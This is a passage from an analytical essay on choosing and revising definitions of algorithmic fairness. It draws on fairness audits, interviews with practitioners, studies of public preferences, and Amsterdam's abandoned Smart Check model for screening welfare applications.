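Antonio Ferrara's thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, replaces the fixed cut-off with a test that depends on the size of the group. The auditor counts the people selected and not selected, inside the group and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor calculates an interval like the one above and reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero. If any count is smaller, the auditor uses a Bayesian method, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and then updates that assumption with the counts. The auditor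 uses the result to simulate many possible values of the gap, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. For the newly arrived children, the interval runs from about 33 points below the others to 6 points above. Because it includes zero, the auditor reports no disparity.

Ferrara compared this test with a fixed cut-off of 10 points on the COMPAS data and on census income data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the fixed cut-off signaled a violation in about half of the splits, while the test never did. For one large group in the income data, the test detected a gap that the cut-off missed.

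When a system rejects 90% of everyone, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the test can conclude that the system disadvantages it. For a smaller group, a finding of "no disparity" is almost no evidence that the system treats the group fairly. The school would learn more about its 20 new arrivals by reading their files and talking to their families, or by combining several years of data. Auditors who test many groups also have to expect false alarms, because at the usual 5% level, one in 20 groups will show a disparity by chance when there is none.

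Any such test also requires data on group membership, such as race, which American lenders often lack and European companies cannot keep indefinitely. If a lender estimates race instead, and the accuracy of those estimates changes over time, the fairness metric can change even if the lender's decisions have not.

### When to repair the model and when to choose again

In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe how a team at Facebook, now Meta, dealt with fairness in systems that were already running. They consider this work never finished, because ideas of fairness, methods of analysis and the products themselves all change. Monitoring may also reveal that several earlier fixes have together caused a new harm.

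The team separates three levels of the problem. At the product level, the company asks whether the product's goals are fair and how to balance different people's interests. At the policy level, it examines the rules that put its values into practice. At the implementation level, it measures whether models and staff follow those rules equally well for every group. Staff here include human reviewers, and the team compared their decisions across groups to infer whether they were applying different standards. Engineers can fix a poor model, but the people responsible for policy have to deal with a bad rule, and leaders may need to rethink a product with the wrong goals.

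This is a company's account of its own approach. It leaves the details of running the process to later work and gives no evidence that repeated review made Facebook's products fairer. Still, the levels help an organization decide what to do after a review. If the reasons for the definition still hold but the system no longer satisfies it, the organization should repair the system. If one of the reasons no longer holds, the organization should choose a definition again, even if the metric looks perfect.

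| What the school finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A new diagnostic test makes the scores less accurate for group B | Retrain the model, keep the definition |
| Teachers discourage more families in group B from accepting places | Change how teachers present the offer, keep the definition |
| Exams no longer identify the children who need help | Find a better label, then reconsider the definition |
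| Staff use the scores to decide who repeats a year | Choose again, because selection now harms people |
| Children wrongly selected fall behind in other subjects | Choose again, because false positives are no longer harmless |
| A new law forbids the comparison or the remedy | Choose again among lawful options |

When base rates change, retraining may be enough if the model has only become less accurate for the new pupils. But if the base rates have become equal, the two definitions the team had to choose between may no longer conflict, and the team should check whether one model can now satisfy both.

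### Does revision weaken accountability?

A school that may change its definition of fairness every July can do so to avoid embarrassing results. If the gap in children reached grew to 12 points but predictive values matched, the school could switch to comparing predictive values. Pluralists already face the risk that people will choose whichever metric a system passes, and yearly changes create that risk again each year. Frequent changes also make it hard for parents to compare one year with the next, or to hold anyone to a promise made under an earlier definition. Ferrara warns that auditors can hide bias by selecting a favorable metric, and urges them to report every metric they test.

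The objection is a good reason to restrict revision, but not to forbid it. A lender that promised demographic parity and maintained it while the minority's scores fell would be consistent but harmful. The school can make opportunistic changes difficult by listing in advance what would reopen the choice and requiring a reason that does not depend on which metric the system currently passes. For example, it could reopen the choice because staff now use the scores to hold children back, but not because the gap is too large, which calls for repairing the system.

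The school should also keep reporting the old metric for several years after a change, so that a failure under the old definition remains visible. Someone other than the deputy principal, who runs the program, should approve the change. These precautions work only if outsiders can compare the new decision with the original record, so the school should publish that record before the first review.

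## Does interdisciplinary practice lead to better choices?

The case for interdisciplinary teams combines three claims: that practitioners know too little to choose a definition alone, that mixed teams choose differently, and that their choices are better. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt that adding a lawyer and a sociologist would help. Researchers have good evidence about what practitioners know but have rarely compared one kind of team with another.

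### What practitioners know

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 people who had built or managed AI systems, on projects in 23 countries. They left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average.

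Some participants confused fairness with accuracy. When the interviewers asked one AI researcher for an example of a fairness concern, he described a COVID-19 dataset and said that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". The tutoring system is 80% accurate in both groups, but a tutoring place in group B is much less likely to go to a child who needs it. Another participant said he had never heard of fairness in AI. The counts below come from what participants said about their own projects, and one person can appear in several rows.

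| What participants reported | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Using explicit fairness metrics | 3 |
| Using general measures such as accuracy instead | 11 |
| Little or no evaluation of fairness | 12 |
| No technique for promoting fairness | 11 |
| No official record of fairness requirements | 10 |
| Leaving fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |
| Putting product features ahead of fairness | 16 |

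The last two rows suggest that ignorance is only part of the problem. A team with more expertise would face the same deadlines. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another, a data science manager, had used demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, and knew software for comparing them, but still said that his organization would give fairness a low priority unless someone made it an explicit product requirement.

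The sample is small, and the researchers found participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, so the counts can't show how common these habits are across the industry. Some participants worked on wireless communication or remote sensing, where protected groups may be irrelevant. Researchers, as well as practitioners, can confuse definitions. In one passage, Boufaied and colleagues themselves describe demographic parity and statistical parity as two definitions that can hardly ever both hold, although these are two names for the same rule.

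In 2019, practitioners described a gap between research and their work to Holstein and colleagues, who interviewed 35 of them and surveyed 267. As Boufaied and colleagues summarize that study, researchers were concentrating on metrics and on algorithms for removing bias, while practitioners worried more about collecting data and about auditing systems with little demographic information. Similarly, in the newer interviews, twelve participants named problems with data as an obstacle to fairness, and only four named unclear definitions or metrics. The choice of definition may matter less than researchers suppose, or most teams may never get far enough to have to make it.

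Practitioners who look for guidance may find little they can use. In *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025) analyzed 65 documents from outside academic journals, such as industry reports and blog posts. The documents defined fairness in various ways and recommended different practices. The researchers note that knowledge about fairness is scattered across law, ethics and engineering, which makes it hard for engineers to write measurable requirements. In the academic literature, Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) classified 95 studies for *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*. They found that most concerned methods and algorithms, with little involvement from industry, and that the results were far from ready for practical use.

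This evidence supports the claim that many practitioners need help from outside their own field, but it does not show that they need a standing team. Some participants gave much better answers after the interviewer defined fairness and offered an example, so training might solve part of the problem. An engineer could also ask a lawyer or statistician for advice when a question comes up.

### Do mixed teams choose differently?

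Most studies of how people from different professions work together lack a comparison group. In 2023, Deng and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and held design workshops with 12, including engineers, managers, researchers and designers. Boufaied and colleagues cite this study as evidence that deadlines and business aims often conflict with fairness. Interviews and workshops can reveal such difficulties, but not what the same people would have decided without colleagues from other fields.

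In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) compared groups that differed in sexual orientation, not discipline. They paired 54 software engineering students at random and asked each pair to score proposed features for a bank's AI lending system from 1 (should not be built) to 4 (should be built immediately). Eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight had no bearing on it. One of the harmful features would single out applicants from poor neighborhoods for extra scrutiny.

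Afterwards, the students privately answered optional questions about their gender, race, sexual orientation, disability and background. The researchers divided the pairs into 13 with at least one LGBTQ member and 14 in which both students were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQ member | Both heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
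| Harmful features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both kinds of correct decision (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Serious mistakes (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

Pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more of the harmful features, but gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones. Overall, they averaged 0.42 more correct decisions per pair, or between five and six more across the 13 pairs. If one of those pairs had made six fewer correct decisions, the advantage would have disappeared. The researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests, so the claim in their paper's title is stronger than the data can support.

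The grouping also makes the result hard to interpret. Students were paired at random, but nobody can assign sexual orientation at random, so the two sets of pairs may have differed in other ways. The researchers chose this characteristic after the task because it split the pairs fairly evenly. A pair of two LGBTQ students would count as diverse, so any difference might come from the students' individual experience rather than from working with someone unlike themselves.

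The most relevant evidence about disciplines comes from the preparation for the experiment. Three reviewers, from software engineering, human-computer interaction and the social sciences, independently classified the features as fair, harmful or neutral. They needed three rounds of discussion and rewording to agree on all of them. This suggests that people from different fields can start with different judgments and reach agreement through discussion, but three people working on short descriptions are far from a test of real teams. The claim that mixed teams choose differently is plausible but nearly untested.

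### How to test whether the choices are better

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports the kind of experiment that could settle such a question, but it studied individuals rather than teams. About 400 AI engineers each built a model to predict people's performance in mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge of AI ethics. They checked 8.2 million predictions against the actual performance of 20,000 people.

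Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives when they had it. The experiment did not vary who worked with whom, so it isn't direct evidence about interdisciplinary teams. But the results suggest that a doctor or teacher who helps an engineer get better data may do more for fairness than a long discussion of metrics.

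A similar experiment on teams would have to compare mixed teams with both teams of engineers and engineers working alone. Otherwise, any improvement might come from having more people. Deciding what counts as a better choice is harder. If one team chooses equal opportunity and another chooses equal predictive values, researchers can't score the answers without taking a side. They could plant a flaw that everyone would recognize once they saw it, such as a label that records medical spending in place of illness, and count how many teams notice. They could also check whether each team's choice was lawful and whether its reasons supported the metric it chose.

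Evidence from systems in use is scarce too. Galdón-Clavell notes that researchers have written a great deal about public-sector AI but published few independent evaluations of deployed systems. In the best-known Dutch case, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020 after finding that it violated the right to private life. The ruling shows that a legal check can stop a system, but it doesn't show that having lawyers on the original team would have led to a fairer design.

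### What affected people choose

Interdisciplinary teams are supposed to listen to affected people, so it matters whether those people would choose differently from experts. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, asked people with no training in AI to assess a model that rated credit applicants as good or bad. Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher. They picked the characteristics they wanted to protect, chose a definition for each one from a list of eight or made up their own, and set the largest departure from perfect fairness they would accept. The researchers analyzed the choices of 26 of the 30 participants. The other four judged the model by whether it used the right information about applicants' ability to pay, not by its results.

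On average, these 26 people protected about six characteristics, and some of their choices went well beyond discrimination law. Sex and being a foreign worker were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, and one participant called the use of telephone records "nonsense". Twelve people chose number of dependents, and 10 chose the purpose of the loan.

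| Definition | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A definition of their own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Twenty of the 26 used different definitions for different characteristics. Their tolerances were mostly strict, averaging 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others and 6% for counterfactual fairness by age. Luo and colleagues contrast these with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow.

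These choices are evidence against the idea that the public would settle on one definition. They also suggest that a team of experts might overlook characteristics that applicants care about. But some of the choices would not achieve what the participants wanted. The study tested counterfactual fairness by changing only one characteristic in a person's record and checking whether the rating changed. A model that doesn't use sex as an input automatically passes this test for sex, even if other information in the record indicates it. People who picked counterfactual fairness, the most popular definition, to remove the influence of an irrelevant characteristic may have got little more than fairness through unawareness.

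The strict limits raise a similar problem. The participants examined results for 200 applicants. Even with 100 applicants in each group and an approval rate of about 70% for both, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 points, so nobody could tell from these data whether the model met a 3% limit. Participants also didn't have to build a model that satisfied their demands. Many of their definitions combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness, which a developer might be unable to satisfy together. Affected people can say what they want protected, but they may need a statistician to tell them whether a definition protects it.

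The participants were also mostly young and well educated, and they considered only one scenario. According to Luo and colleagues, participants in an earlier study of predictions about child maltreatment tended to keep the same definition for every protected characteristic. That study offered only three group-fairness definitions and fewer characteristics, so the difference may come from the options offered rather than the subject. In both studies, participants wanted to look more closely at individual cases than a comparison of group averages allows.

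Much of the earlier research on public preferences avoided showing people the mathematics, so it is hard to know whether they understood what they were choosing. Luo and colleagues showed participants formulas, charts and individual cases. They judged from the participants' spoken reasoning that all of them understood, but did not report a separate test of comprehension. Nine participants said the definitions and terms took considerable time and effort to understand, and ten changed their priorities during the session. An organization that surveys the public for five minutes should therefore not treat the answers as settled views.

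Asking people to choose a definition of fairness also assumes that they accept the system, because no definition could express opposition to using it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research on benefit recipients' attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. Offering a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

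Amsterdam faced this kind of opposition when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. Caseworkers screen each application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations.

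Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that fraud investigators and data scientists developed the model together. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also consulted a university laboratory and took informal advice from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who came to believe that the system had unfixable problems. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official Dutch entry, lists further assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights.

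The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and their advocates. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021. After its comments, the city removed some variables, including ones that could introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022, after two more meetings, the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

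A simple example supports the council's concern. Suppose a model finds 80% of fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 applications, it would flag 24 of the 30 fraudulent ones and 194 of the 970 honest ones, so only 11% of the people it flagged would have committed fraud. The city's label covered any application that deserved investigation, not only fraudulent ones, so its model could be right more often than this. But the council had asked whether the problem was large enough to justify screening everyone, which no fairness metric measures.

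The city went ahead and had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows, with figures for the original model, how much depended on the choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
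| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share. Officials reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm people and wanted to spread that harm evenly across groups. They rejected the last measure because they thought it reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

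This is a reasoned choice, but it has a drawback. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that did not need investigation. The figures imply that this second share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, their false positive rate would still have been 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. The same share of each group would then be wrongly flagged, but among applicants who did not need investigation, those who were not Dutch would still be more likely to be flagged.

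Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which few organizations do, and found the opposite pattern, with more mistakes against Dutch people and women.

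The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the reverse. This removed most of the gap in the false positive share between the two groups, but it widened the gap in mistakes among people who had been flagged and increased a gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap but not narrowing several at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

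In mid-2023, the city used the adjusted model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigating. In late November, the city announced it was abandoning the project.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced investigations but might not have fixed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because the pilot lasted only a few months. The city also couldn't tell whether caseworkers would have done better on the same applications,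 because the model had replaced them completely.

The figures have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. It also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

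Amsterdam's experience gives some support to broad consultation. The Participation Council changed which variables the model used, and the city gave a reason for its definition that others could examine. It tested the model before relying on it, disclosed the results and stopped when they were bad. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

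But the process did not produce a fair or effective model, and good procedure could not make up for unrepresentative training data. The city stopped after four years because of the pilot's results, although the people most likely to be affected had asked it to stop more than a year earlier. One case can't show what would have happened without consultation. A less careful city might have kept a worse model in use, or a smaller team might have reached the same conclusion sooner.

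### Time, authority and vocabulary

Consultation is slow. The credit study's sessions with 30 people lasted nearly two hours each, or about 55 hours in total, not counting preparation or analysis, and every session needed a researcher. Small organizations can't do this for every model, but they can reserve it for decisions that could seriously harm people and use simpler checks elsewhere. The time also has to be compared with the consequences of a mistake. Amsterdam might have avoided much of its four-year effort by spending a few weeks on training data or on the case for screening everyone.

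A team also needs the authority to change the project. In the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, only four of 26 participants said that managers or other leaders took part in interpreting fairness requirements. Without leaders involved, technical staff who find a problem may be unable to delay a release. The data science manager's remark about product requirements suggests that making fairness a condition for launch, with a named person responsible for it, could partly solve this problem.

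Giving affected people more authority creates a further problem, because they disagree with one another. Luo and colleagues suggest choosing the most popular combination of protected characteristic and definition of fairness, negotiating until people agree, or using mathematical methods to satisfy as many demands as possible. They acknowledge that a majority may share society's prejudices and that negotiations may reach deadlock. If only a few people in a consultation are disabled, for example, a vote on which groups to protect could leave them out. The law already protects some groups regardless of their size, so a team should treat those protections as a minimum and use consultation to add to them.

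Differences in vocabulary can waste much of the time a team has. One participant in the interviews said that fairness had taken on different meanings across her team, which had no clear metrics. Definitions alone may not help, since even specialists confuse them. Counts of people are easier to discuss. If a team sees how many applicants each option would wrongly flag, its members can debate the numbers that matter without first learning the names of the metrics.

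### Consultation as cover

A more serious objection is that consultation can make a decision look legitimate when the organization has already made it. Amsterdam's pilot gives this objection some support. The Participation Council first saw the plan about two years after design began, and the city continued after the council asked it to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, later said that the council was never going to support the idea as a whole and that there was "too much emotion" in the group. If the council's opposition could not have changed the decision, the meetings could affect only the details. The public register still contains the claim that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice does on almost all sensitive characteristics, although new biases appeared in the pilot.

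One reply is that details matter to applicants, and removing a variable such as age is a real change. Another is that an advisory committee should not have a veto, because elected officials also answer to taxpayers and to applicants who might be better off with a model than with biased caseworkers. De Koning said that the city took an experimental approach and was prepared to find that the model did not work. The city did abandon the model, so the whole process was probably not for show.

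These replies justify giving elected officials the final decision, but they don't justify asking for advice too late to affect it. A city can meet much of the objection by consulting people before it commits money to a model and by including the option of not building one. It can also publish their objections with its answers, and state in advance what results would end the project. Some people would still be opposed after those steps. A benefit recipient may understand the proposal and still think that no algorithm should judge her application. The city should record her view as a reason against the system, even if it goes ahead.

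A fixed metric, such as the impact ratio in New York City's hiring law, would make this kind of theater harder because officials could not choose the definition themselves. But Amsterdam would still have had to decide whether to screen every applicant, which past cases to learn from and how many people to investigate. A city could make these decisions without consulting anyone and still publish the required number.
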